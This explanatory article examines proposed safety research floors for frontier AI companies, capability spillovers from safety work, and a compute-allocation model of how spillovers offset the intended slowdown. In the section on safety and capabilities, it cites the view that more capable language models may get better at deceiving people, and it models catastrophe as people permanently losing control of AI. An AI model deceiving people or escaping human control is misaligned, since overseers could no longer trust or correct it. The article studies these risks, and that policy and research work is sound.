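# Capability spillovers from mandated AI safety research

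## Safety research floors and why they are expected to slow capabilities

A safety floor is a rule or agreement that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) company to spend at least a stated share of its computing power or research budget on safety research. Safety research is work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm, such as testing them for dangerous behaviour or finding ways to keep them under human control. Recent proposals for floors are intended both to increase this research and to slow progress in what AI models can do, since computing power spent on safety cannot be used to build stronger models. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Some safety work also makes models more capable or more profitable, and this side effect, called a capability spillover, offsets part of the slowdown.

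Floors drew new attention in 2026 as part of a wider debate about deliberately slowing AI development, which advocates call pacing. In the summer more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. A week later the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan that includes a floor. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

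### What frontier companies spend compute on

Compute is computing power, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the hours those chips spend working. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three main uses of compute at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. The first is inference, which means running finished models for customers to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods for building them. The third is safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm.

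A real ledger would have more lines, such as entries for classifiers that watch for misuse and for idle chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, include both in the accounts of compute that they want companies to publish regularly. In their hypothetical example, capability research takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4%.

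These uses compete because a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a customer or train a stronger model at the same time. Anthropic, in a 2026 filing that Gan cites, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Its bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. But spending relieves the shortage slowly, because the company procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the chips come into use. Over a few months, the amount of compute is therefore nearly fixed, and a company that gives more of it to safety has to give less to other uses.

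### Proposed floors

The best-known forerunner of safety research floors was a voluntary pledge by OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to act as people intend. Whether it kept the pledge was later disputed. A floor is a share of whatever compute a company has, so the required amount grows with the company, but OpenAI pledged a share of a stock fixed in 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the entire 2023 stock would be less than 4% of what it held three years later, and the pledged fifth would be less than 1%.

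Also in 2023, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least one third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in 2024, and Gan counts it among the precursors of the pacing proposals. It is the highest of the proposed percentages, but it applies to spending rather than compute. R&D budgets pay for salaries as well as chips, so a company could get partway to the target by hiring people while leaving most of its compute on existing work. "Ethical use" also includes more than the research that later proposals cover.

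The AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require each frontier company to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research, publishing the results and code with limited exceptions, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The floor would start at around 5%, a level meant to be low enough that no great harm would follow even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would then adjust the rules until the floor seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and raise it to something like 25%. A second minimum would reserve about 70% of compute for outside customers, leaving no more than 5% for capability research once the safety floor reached 25%. The group would like a pilot floor of between 5% and 20% before any of this, mainly because the publication rules need working out in practice.

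*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), calls for companies to commit to the same percentage by the time AI reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many AI tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and in the forecast that ptd uses, AI that scores about 210 outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Companies would therefore have to reach 25% shortly before that point, and go higher afterwards.

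ptd bases the numbers on analogies with nuclear power. Safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, at the lower bound, and 25% is the midpoint. For the trigger, ptd compares the damage from Chernobyl, about $700 billion, with that from what is arguably the costliest AI attack so far, $3 billion to $6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. The 36 points between 169 and 205 would then multiply the damage by about 150, which brings an AI attack into Chernobyl's range. ptd admits that the rule is heavily simplified and that 25% is too little, but defends the proposal as something companies might accept and as a precedent for stricter measures. That is a fair political argument, but the figure is poorly supported as an estimate of how much safety research advanced AI needs, because what a reactor's builders spend on known hazards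 is almost no guide to how much compute it takes to understand new ones. The AI Futures Project offers its own 25% only as an example, so the agreement between the two proposals is not independent support for the number.

### Law and practice in December 2026

A safety research floor is still a proposal. The AI Futures Project describes it as something the US government could impose. Two of the main laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, cover safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, but neither sets a minimum share of compute or budget for safety research.

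The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 does not set a floor for safety research. Its commitments are voluntary, and in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for them. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists these dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. A company could do all of this without moving any compute into safety research.

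Outsiders cannot easily establish how much compute companies already give to safety. The best figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute. The estimate covers a single week, 13 to 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It is also the company's own count, and because much research serves both safety and capability, the percentage depends on which projects Anthropic classifies as safety. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such metrics, and expects the numbers to shift if the industry agrees to slow down.

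The 6% is a share of research compute, while the AI Futures floor is a share of all compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending goes to serving paying customers. If that much does go to customers and all the rest goes to research, safety research gets about 4% of all compute. This estimate is rough, because it combines one week of chip use with spending over a longer period and counts some ordinary internal use as research. Still, it suggests that a 5% floor would require little more of Anthropic than it does now, apart from the duty to publish, and that a 25% floor would require about six times its current share of compute for safety.

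The nearest recent figure for OpenAI is for safety monitoring rather than safety research. In August 2026 the company said its new monitoring used about 20% additional compute, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Monitoring means watching models at work, and it uses compute for as long as the models run, whether or not anyone learns anything new from it. A floor that counted monitoring as safety research could leave a company close to compliance on the day it took effect. Regulators would also need some way to check what a company reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular company reports on compute use, verified by third-party auditors, and argues that nearly every plan for pacing depends on them. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs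 to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley).

### The slowdown argument

A safety research floor is expected to slow capabilities because it moves some compute from capability research to safety research. Capability research produces stronger models and depends on compute. With less compute, capability researchers can train less and test fewer ideas, so each new level of capability should arrive later than it would without the floor.

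Compute matters here because AI research is largely trial and error. As Tadepalli explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), researchers think of changes to a model or its training, then need chips to run the experiments that show which ones help. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company also had strong reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI's share falls below half after accounting for this expansion. The result comes from a model of how labour and compute combine, so it is suggestive at best, but it points to compute as a real constraint on the pace of research.

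However, a floor slows capabilities only if the compute for it comes out of capability research. Gan assumes a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. To meet a floor of 25%, this company must move another 20 percentage points to safety. If it takes them all from capability research, that share drops from 50% to 30%. If it takes them all from customers, their share drops from 45% to 25%, capability research keeps its 50% and, in Gan's model, every new capability arrives on the original date. The AI Futures Project's second minimum, which reserves compute for customers, prevents this. With 70% reserved for customers, capability research can have at most 30% without a safety floor and 5% with a floor of 25%.

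Speed also falls less than compute does. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so a company that halves the share of its compute used for capability research keeps about 70% of its former pace. Because its total stock of chips keeps growing, capability research may soon have more compute than before the floor, though less than it would have had without one. A moderate floor therefore delays progress but does not stop it.

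A related policy would cap the share of compute that may go to capabilities. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development) by a year. They call the estimate rough, and it does not apply to a safety research floor, because the two policies treat mixed research in opposite ways. Their proposal counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count harmless work as capability research than let work that speeds up AI escape the limit. A project that serves both ends therefore uses up a company's allowance under a cap, but under a floor it can help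 fill the safety quota while the company keeps any capability gains.

The simple argument that a floor slows capabilities treats every chip moved to safety research as lost to capabilities, which assumes that safety work adds nothing to them. The AI Futures Project, which proposes a floor, expects instead that "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities", and it warns that even legitimate safety research can produce capability gains. If it is right, a floor delays capabilities less than the share of chips moved to safety would suggest, and how much less depends on which kinds of safety work companies do.

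## What counts as a capability spillover

A capability spillover is the amount by which safety work speeds up capability progress, compared with not doing that work. The definition covers effects regardless of intent, so a project that aims only at safety can still have a large spillover. Measuring one requires estimating how fast capabilities would have advanced without the project, which nobody can observe.

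### The comparison behind the definition

Gan measures how much a policy slows AI by counting how many months later each level of capability arrives than on a reference path. Spillovers can be measured the same way, and months are a convenient unit. Let T₀ be the date AI reaches a given level of capability without the safety work, and T₁ the date with it. If capability research gets the same compute in both cases, the spillover at that level is T₀ − T₁.

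The condition about compute separates the spillover from the slowdown that a floor causes. Suppose a level of capability would arrive after 18 months without a floor, and a floor moves chips from capability research to safety research. If those chips sat idle, the level would arrive after 22 months. The safety research done on them brings that forward to 21 months, so the spillover is one month, although the floor still delays the level by three months overall.

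A discovery counts as a spillover only to the extent that safety research made it happen sooner. If a safety team finds a better training method in March and a capability team would have found it in April, the safety work gave developers the method one month early, however important the method turns out to be. Later models would arrive a full month sooner only if all other progress depended on the method. If it instead makes research 10% faster, having it 30 days early saves about three days.

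The effect of a spillover depends heavily on when capability researchers would have found the method themselves. Gan's scenario covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts, while growing compute doubles research capacity every year. Suppose that on the first day, safety work produces a method that speeds up research by 10%. If capability researchers would have found it a month later, Gan's equations imply that AI reaches the final level about one day early. The company gains three days' worth of research in that first month, but by the end it has almost three times the research capacity and could do the same work in about a day. If nobody else would have found the method, AI reaches the final level about a month early.

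The comparison also leaves out spillovers from safety work that companies would do anyway. Anthropic already gives about 6% of its research compute to safety, and any capability gains from that work are part of the pace of progress without a floor. A floor causes spillovers only through additional work, meaning safety work that companies do because of the floor.

Regulators cannot observe what would have happened without a given project, so the existing proposals sort activities by kind. Westover and Sheffield stress that their definition of capability activities does not perfectly measure whether an activity will improve capabilities. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but it is a poor guide to spillovers, because an experiment that uses little compute can produce a valuable idea.

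### How safety work speeds up capabilities

A capability spillover is most direct when a safety method also improves training. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing extreme risks from AI, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Developers have used it on general tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences can make it more generally intelligent.

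Other safety work produces tools that are also useful outside safety. Software that shows what happens inside a model can help engineers find out why a training run failed, and a system built to run thousands of safety tests can run other tests too. Such tools may speed up many projects slightly, which makes their effect hard to trace. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) notes that techniques for inspecting and aligning models can support engineering, and gives this as one reason not to do such research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

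A safer product can also earn more money, some of which the company spends on chips for capability research. This effect is slow, and it occurs only if the product attracts customers who would otherwise have stayed away, since revenue the company would have earned anyway is not an effect of the safety work.

Some safety problems prevent a model from being used at all. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports AI safety researcher Adam Gleave's view that unreliability is one of the main barriers to real-world use. A company that solves such a problem can release a model sooner. Release does not make the model more capable, but it brings in revenue and data. Dean and Larsen's example accounts include a separate entry for customer use that feeds back into training. A more reliable model can also be given more freedom in the company's internal research, which speeds up that research without any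 release.

A floor on compute does not stop a company from training staff on safety projects and later moving them, with their skills, to capability research. A comment in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that incremental safety research draws more talent into capability work. The comment poses this as a "what if" and gives no evidence. Talent could also move the other way if a floor leads capability researchers to take up safety projects.

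Finally, rivals can use published results, which matters for the AI Futures Project's floor because it includes a duty to publish. A result that only helps weaker companies catch up doesn't change the pace of the most advanced models, at least at first, but the frontier moves faster if the leading company learns something from a smaller rival.

### Relabelling, the alignment tax and free safety gains

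Relabelling means reporting capability or product work as safety work without changing what anyone does. Suppose a company trains a new coding model and records the training run as alignment research to meet its safety quota on paper. The model arrives when it would have without the quota. This is not a spillover, because the company did no safety work that could have caused one, and the quota did not slow capability work, so there is no delay for a spillover to offset.

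The aim of the work helps to tell the two apart. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple account: research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On this account, a project with a spillover is still safety research, but the coding model is not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the account conflicts with some of the ways safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. It is also hard for a regulator to apply, because a project can have several aims and outsiders see only those the company writes down.

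The alignment tax is the performance that a model loses when developers make it safe. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberately altered pictures often lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones. One project can involve both a tax and a spillover, because a safeguard may reduce a model's performance and still attract customers whose money pays for capability research.

Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage research that reduces how much safety features lower a model's capabilities, because future developers will weigh the features' drawbacks against their benefits when deciding which to include. Whether such research adds to capabilities depends on what a company would otherwise have done. Suppose a safeguard lowers a model's score on some test by five points, and research reduces the loss to one point. The model's score is then four points higher if the company would have used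 the old safeguard, but one point lower if the company would have used no safeguard and adopts this one because the loss is small.

Safety can also improve as a by-product of capability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, makes models more accurate and more robust. A better understanding of the world may also help an AI agent avoid unintended consequences. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page of an online AI safety textbook, says that language models get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable, but may also get better at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default.

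Some researchers think that safety progress depends on capability progress. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* presents the argument for this view, that stronger models let researchers study new phenomena such as deception, and the argument against it, that models far behind the frontier are enough for new techniques and discoveries. Hendrycks and Mazeika lean toward the second view because they see many important safety problems that need no new capabilities, and they expect the rest of the field to supply stronger models anyway. But even if safety research does need stronger models, building them is capability research with a safety benefit, and counting it toward a floor would defeat the purpose of slowing capability research.

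### What "capability" means

People use "capability" in several senses, and the choice of sense affects which safety work counts as having a spillover. It can mean raw ability, or what a model can do at its best, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika call general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making decisions in sequence. It can also mean usefulness to customers. A bank will pay more for a model that makes fewer careless mistakes, even if the model can't solve harder problems than before. Some people care mainly about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to design weapons or speeding up AI research.

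A model's capability, safety and usefulness can change independently. Training a model to refuse requests about weapons makes ordinary use less dangerous, but anyone who gets past the refusal can still draw on the underlying ability. Adapting a model to fill in a particular company's invoices makes it more useful without making it much more capable. Westover and Sheffield leave "narrow product development" out of their capability total, so their classification does not count everything customers value as capability.

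Raw ability is the best measure for judging a floor, because floors are meant to slow the growth of what the most advanced models can do. Usefulness to customers also raises raw ability by bringing in money for research, but adding it to the spillover would count the same improvement twice. How much a spillover matters depends on how dangerous it is. The ability to do AI research deserves particular weight because it speeds up further progress. In Gan's scenario, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. But Gan's model puts all capability on a single scale, so it cannot distinguish a gain in research ability from an equal gain in something harmless.

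Even raw ability has no clear boundary. Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a questionnaire for researchers to assess their own safety papers. Its examples of general capabilities include helpfulness and executing clear instructions, as well as reasoning and planning. Much alignment research tries to make models do what people ask, so by this list it would count as capability work almost by definition.

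### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general capability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. In their example, a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure either by making the model safer but no more capable, or by improving both its safety and its general capability. They consider the benefit of the second approach less clear, because greater intelligence can help a model avoid failures but can also make it more destructive. They therefore advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities and, as a further precaution, to avoid raising general capabilities at all.

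A capability spillover depends on when capabilities arrive, which comparing models does not show. A safety technique may make a model much more capable and still have almost no spillover if a capability team was about to introduce the same technique. Research tools and extra revenue can speed up progress even when the models being compared do not change.

Truthfulness is a single safety goal that covers different kinds of work. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs about the world. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. An honest model reports what it internally represents as true. Greater accuracy clearly advances general capabilities, so they recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty. This division works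 well if spillovers are measured by raw ability, but less well if they are measured by commercial value, because businesses also want models that express uncertainty. A calibrated model may sell better than an equally accurate one that is always confident.

Critch, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, takes the opposing view that no field of technical research is certain to help humanity, because the outcome depends on who uses the ideas and how. An obedient AI will also obey someone who wants help building an unsafe AI, and tools for understanding models can help developers build them faster. Critch expects advances in safety and alignment to almost always bring powerful AI sooner, because companies quickly use better control over their models to ship products and improve their internal tools.

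Critch supports this with examples rather than measurements, and the claim is more about the direction of the effect than its size. Even if all safety work speeds up capabilities at least a little, some projects could do so a hundred times more than others, and a floor could still favour the projects with small effects. But Critch is right that tests on a model alone cannot determine a technique's effect on capabilities, because the same technique may do little in an academic paper that few people read and a great deal in the training code of a leading company.

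### Hard cases

A jailbreak filter blocks prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It doesn't change the model's raw ability, and Dean and Larsen put such filters in a category separate from research of either kind. The filter has a spillover if it changes what the company does, for example by leading it to release a model it would otherwise have held back, which brings in revenue and data sooner. If the company would have released the model anyway, users will mostly notice that the filter blocks some harmless requests by mistake, which is a form of alignment tax.

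A fix for false answers may teach the model more facts, which makes it more accurate and therefore more capable. It may instead teach the model to say when it is unsure, which barely changes its raw ability. Even a fix that adds a lot of ability may have a small spillover, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce errors and a product team would soon have found something similar. For the same reason, the fix may add little safety that would not have come anyway.

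Methods that change a finished model's behaviour from the inside are harder to judge. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents techniques for reading and adjusting a model's internal representations. It answers on the questionnaire that the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so general capabilities do not broadly improve. That is reasonable as a claim about raw ability, but a fixed model may have abilities that it rarely uses, and a nudge that brings them out makes it more capable in practice. Understanding how one model works could also help developers design the next.

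*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes testing models by looking for contradictions in their answers, which is useful when people cannot tell which answers are correct. Its researchers deliberately cut all ideas for improving capabilities. Rivals therefore cannot learn those ideas from the paper, but the researchers still know them. A developer can also use the tests to find where a model fails and decide what to train next.

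*The Expertise Problem* (2022) deals with learning from specialised human feedback. In the questionnaire, its researchers said they hoped to make RLHF more capable so that AI could help with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as alignment research. They also accepted that better reward models, which predict how people would rate an output, might further improve the capabilities of leading systems. Those gains would count as a spillover even if the safety benefit were larger, because the definition does not subtract safety benefits from capability gains. As with the other two papers, these are the researchers' judgements of their own work, so they are more useful as examples than as evidence of what the work caused.

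A proof that a training method is unsafe could speed up or slow down capabilities progress. If the company drops the method for a slower one, progress slows and the spillover is negative. If the method would have failed after months of expensive training, the proof frees that compute for something better. Hendrycks and Mazeika count identifying dead ends among the ways research can help a field, and a dead end for safety is sometimes a dead end for capabilities too. Publishing the proof could also speed up a less careful rival if it reveals that the method produces powerful models. A proof about a method that every company has already abandoned has no spillover.

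## How much of the slowdown a spillover removes

The offset is the share of a floor's expected slowdown that spillovers remove. If a floor would slow capability progress by 20% and spillovers reduce that to 15%, the offset is a quarter. Its size depends on how much safety compute contributes to capabilities and on which other uses that compute is taken from. Gan's model combines both factors in one formula, but nobody has measured its most important parameter.

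### The formula

Gan compares a company's pace of capability progress with its pace in a reference case that has no floor:

relative pace = ((x + χs) / (x₀ + χs₀))^ε

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and s is the share for safety research. In the reference case, these shares are x₀ = 50% and s₀ = 5%, and customers get the other 45%. A relative pace of 0.8 means capabilities advance 80% as fast as they would with the reference shares, given the same stock of chips and equally capable models to help with the research.

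The spillover coefficient, χ (chi), is how much a unit of safety compute advances capabilities, as a fraction of what the same unit would do in capability research. Gan sets χ to 0.2 whenever the model includes a spillover, so five chips doing safety research advance capabilities as much as one chip doing capability research. The company's effective capability compute is x + χs.

The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. With Gan's value of 1/2, a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Tadepalli uses a similar value, 0.45, from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In that model, software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

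The reference case also has a spillover, from the 5% of compute that already goes to safety. Dividing by x₀ + χs₀ accounts for this, so the relative pace changes only when the company changes its shares of compute.

### Three ways to reach 25%

Suppose a floor raises safety research from 5% to 25% of compute and the company takes all 20 points from capability research, which drops from 50% to 30%. Without a spillover, the relative pace is the square root of 30/50, or 0.775, so progress slows by 22.5%. With χ = 0.2, the safety research is worth another 5 points of capability research, which brings effective capability compute to 35%. In the reference case it is 51%, because the original 5% of safety research adds 1 point. The square root of 35/51 is 0.828, so progress slows by 17.2%, and the spillover removes about a quarter of the slowdown. In Gan's 18-month scenario, this floor delays the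 final level of capability by 3.0 months without a spillover and by 2.2 months with one.

If the company takes the 20 points from customers instead, capability research keeps its 50%, and the floor affects capabilities only through the spillover. With a spillover, the floor speeds up the progress it was meant to slow. It raises effective capability compute from 51% to 55% and the pace by about 4%, so the final level arrives almost two weeks earlier.

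The AI Futures Project's proposed minimums leave capability research with 5% of compute, safety with 25% and customers with 70%. The spillover again adds 5 percentage points, but here that doubles effective capability compute, from 5% to 10%. This raises the pace from 32% to 44% of the reference pace.

The spillover removes about a fifth of this slowdown measured by pace and about a third measured in months, with the final level arriving 10.3 months late instead of 15.1. The two measures differ because a company that is already very slow saves a lot of time from a small gain in speed. The spillover could decide whether the policy is acceptable, because Gan does not let any level of capability slip by more than 12 months, on the assumption that a rival needs about a year to catch up. Under the AI Futures shares, the delay stays within that limit only with a spillover.

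Other values of χ give the following relative paces, all with ε = 1/2:

| χ | Capability research gives up 20 points | Customers give up 20 points | AI Futures shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 100% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 102% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 104% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 109% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 117% | 74% |

The offset depends much less on ε than the slowdown does. When the 20 points come from capability research, the slowdown without a spillover ranges from 14% at ε = 0.3 to 40% at ε = 1, but a χ of 0.2 always removes between 22% and 25% of it. The reference shares also have little effect on the offset. Gan cites estimates that research used between half and three quarters of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic in recent years. If capability research starts at 65% instead of 50%, the same floor slows progress by 17% without a spillover and by 13% with one, still an offset of a little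 under a quarter.

A model with a different structure leads to a similar estimate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), capability is measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability. A single cut in a company's research share would then mainly delay its progress by the time the growing stock of chips takes to make up the loss. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a cut from 50% to 30% puts the company 4.4 months behind without a spillover and 3.3 months behind with one, so the spillover again removes about a quarter of the delay.

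### The break-even rule

Whether a floor slows capabilities at all depends on a comparison of two numbers. Suppose the floor adds an amount Δ to the safety share, and a fraction f of that amount comes out of capability research. The capability share becomes x₀ − fΔ and the safety share becomes s₀ + Δ. Effective capability compute is then:

x₀ − fΔ + χ(s₀ + Δ) = x₀ + χs₀ + (χ − f)Δ

The first two terms on the right are the reference value, so a floor reduces effective compute and slows progress only if the spillover coefficient χ is smaller than f, the fraction of the floor's compute that comes from capability research. The value of ε affects how much the pace changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

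With χ = 0.2, a floor that adds 20 points to safety speeds capabilities up if it takes fewer than 4 of them from capability research. If it takes 10, the pace falls by 6%, compared with 11% without the spillover, so the spillover removes a little over 40% of the slowdown. For moderate floors, the share removed is roughly χ/f, where f is the fraction of the added safety points taken from capability research. The same spillover therefore removes about twice as large a share of the slowdown when half the points come from serving customers as when they all come from capability research.

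Safety research on idle chips, like safety research on chips taken from customers, takes no compute from capability research, so any spillover from it is a net gain in speed. In Dean and Larsen's example accounts, 7% of compute is idle, including spare chips kept ready and new racks not yet in use.

A company that can choose where to find the compute may well choose to protect capability research. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company keeps chips for research even though customers would buy more computing power than it sells, which implies that it values those chips more than the revenue they would bring in. Other companies may value them differently, but a floor with no rule about the source of the compute could easily result in a low f.

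The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers rules this out. Its proposal takes 45 points from capability research and gives 20 to safety and 25 to customers. By the same formula, the whole package would speed up capabilities only if χ exceeded 2.25, meaning that safety research advanced capabilities more than twice as efficiently as research designed to do so.

### The cost of not knowing

A regulator may have to set compute shares before anyone knows whether safety research has a spillover. Gan compares 13 versions of the scenario to estimate how much this ignorance worsens the outcome. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, whether its findings still protect against stronger models, whether it gains from a growing stock of chips, whether the danger continues after AI reaches the final level, and whether there is a spillover.

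The regulator has to choose one fixed set of shares that respects both the 12-month limit on delay and a service budget in every version. The service budget caps what customers lose through less computing power or later access to better models. In the baseline, the cap is 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. For each version, Gan then compares the probability of catastrophe (people permanently losing control of AI) under these shares with the lowest probability a regulator could have reached by knowing the truth in advance.

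Not knowing about the spillover raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. In the ten versions without a spillover, not knowing the rest raises it by at most 0.15 points. The gap remains when the model's other settings are changed. Across 12 variants, not knowing about the spillover adds between 7.2 and 10.7 points, while not knowing the rest adds at most 1.13.

Most of this loss arises because a regulator who doesn't know whether there will be a spillover has to stay within the budget in case there is none. If the chips that AI development frees at the end can all serve customers, the best fixed shares are 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. With these shares, the probability of catastrophe is 58.1% without a spillover and 58.7% with one, so faster progress adds only about half a point. But a spillover also brings customers better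 models sooner, partly making up for the services they lose. A regulator who knew there would be a spillover could therefore require more safety research within the same budget and bring the probability down to about 53.2%. The maximum of 5.9 points comes from a version in which safety research also becomes more productive as the stock of chips grows.

In Gan's model, a spillover that the regulator knows about makes catastrophe less likely, contrary to the usual worry. This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that earlier capabilities are a benefit to customers that the regulator can trade for more safety, which a regulator who only wanted delay would not accept. The second is that safety research produces as much knowledge about safety when it has a spillover as when it has none. If the projects that help capabilities most produce the least knowledge about safety, the reduction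 in risk shrinks and could disappear.

The probabilities are assumptions, and Gan says they are not estimates. Gan takes the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce it to 40%, also from that example. Gan also runs a case that starts at 25%. With the danger scaled down in the same way, not knowing would add about 2 percentage points to the risk instead of almost 6. The finding that spillovers matter more than the other unknowns is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

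### Where the value of χ comes from

The 0.2 figure is also an assumption. To project the effects of its proposal, the AI Futures Project assumed that devoting 25% of compute to safety research would help capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capability research, a ratio of 0.2. The group adds that the projection could equally describe a company that gives 90% of its compute to customers and uses the rest for capabilities. It offers no data for the 0.2 figure. Gan uses the same value, but takes so much of the scenario from the group's example that the match is hardly independent evidence.

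Safety researchers have also guessed at the effect in online debates. One guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, while another 10% of people doing capability work would speed it up by perhaps 3%. The ratio of these figures implies that χ is below about one third. Using the 1% in Gan's formula instead, with the other 90% of researchers working on capabilities, gives a limit of about 0.18. The guess, which the researcher called rough, concerns people rather than chips. It gives some reason to doubt values of χ near 1, but is too imprecise to distinguish 0.2 from 0.02. Others objected that people concerned with safety have produced some of the most valuable ideas in AI. If so, an estimate based on the number of researchers would understate the effect.

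To measure χ properly, a company would have to change its safety compute while keeping its capability research the same, and someone would have to observe the change in pace. Gan lists the data needed to test the model, including research compute, customer use, idle chips and capability progress. Little of this is public. Gan notes that even Anthropic's 6% figure for safety relies on best-effort labels.

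The effect would be hard to detect even with good data. When customers give up the compute, a fivefold increase in safety research raises the pace by only 4% at χ = 0.2. In Gan's scenario, the growing stock of chips alone raises research capacity by that much in about three weeks.

Judging research results one at a time would be more practical. As an alternative to mandatory publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights its safety research produces, and that regulators adjust the floor accordingly. The auditors would still be guessing at the future value of new ideas, but they would have findings to examine.

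The value of χ depends on what counts as safety research under a given floor. It should be close to zero under Dean and Larsen's rule, which excludes mixed research from the safety total. It will be higher under a floor that counts mixed research. χ is probably still well below 1, because a company has good reason to do highly profitable safety work without being told to.

### Safety compute as a substitute

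The formula adds safety compute to capability compute, as if a company could replace one with the other at a fixed rate. If a company put all its compute into safety research, its effective capability compute under the formula would be 20%, against 51% in the reference case, and capabilities would still advance at 63% of the reference pace. That is hard to believe, because somebody has to train new models before a discovery can make them more capable.

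It may be more realistic to assume that safety research makes capability research more productive, so that its effect depends on how much capability research there is. Suppose giving 25% of compute to safety raises the pace of the remaining capability research by 4%, the same gain as when customers give up the compute. If capability research falls to 30% of compute, the pace is 80% of the reference pace, compared with 83% in Gan's formula. Under the AI Futures shares, the pace is 33%, compared with 44% in the formula, and the spillover removes almost none of the slowdown.

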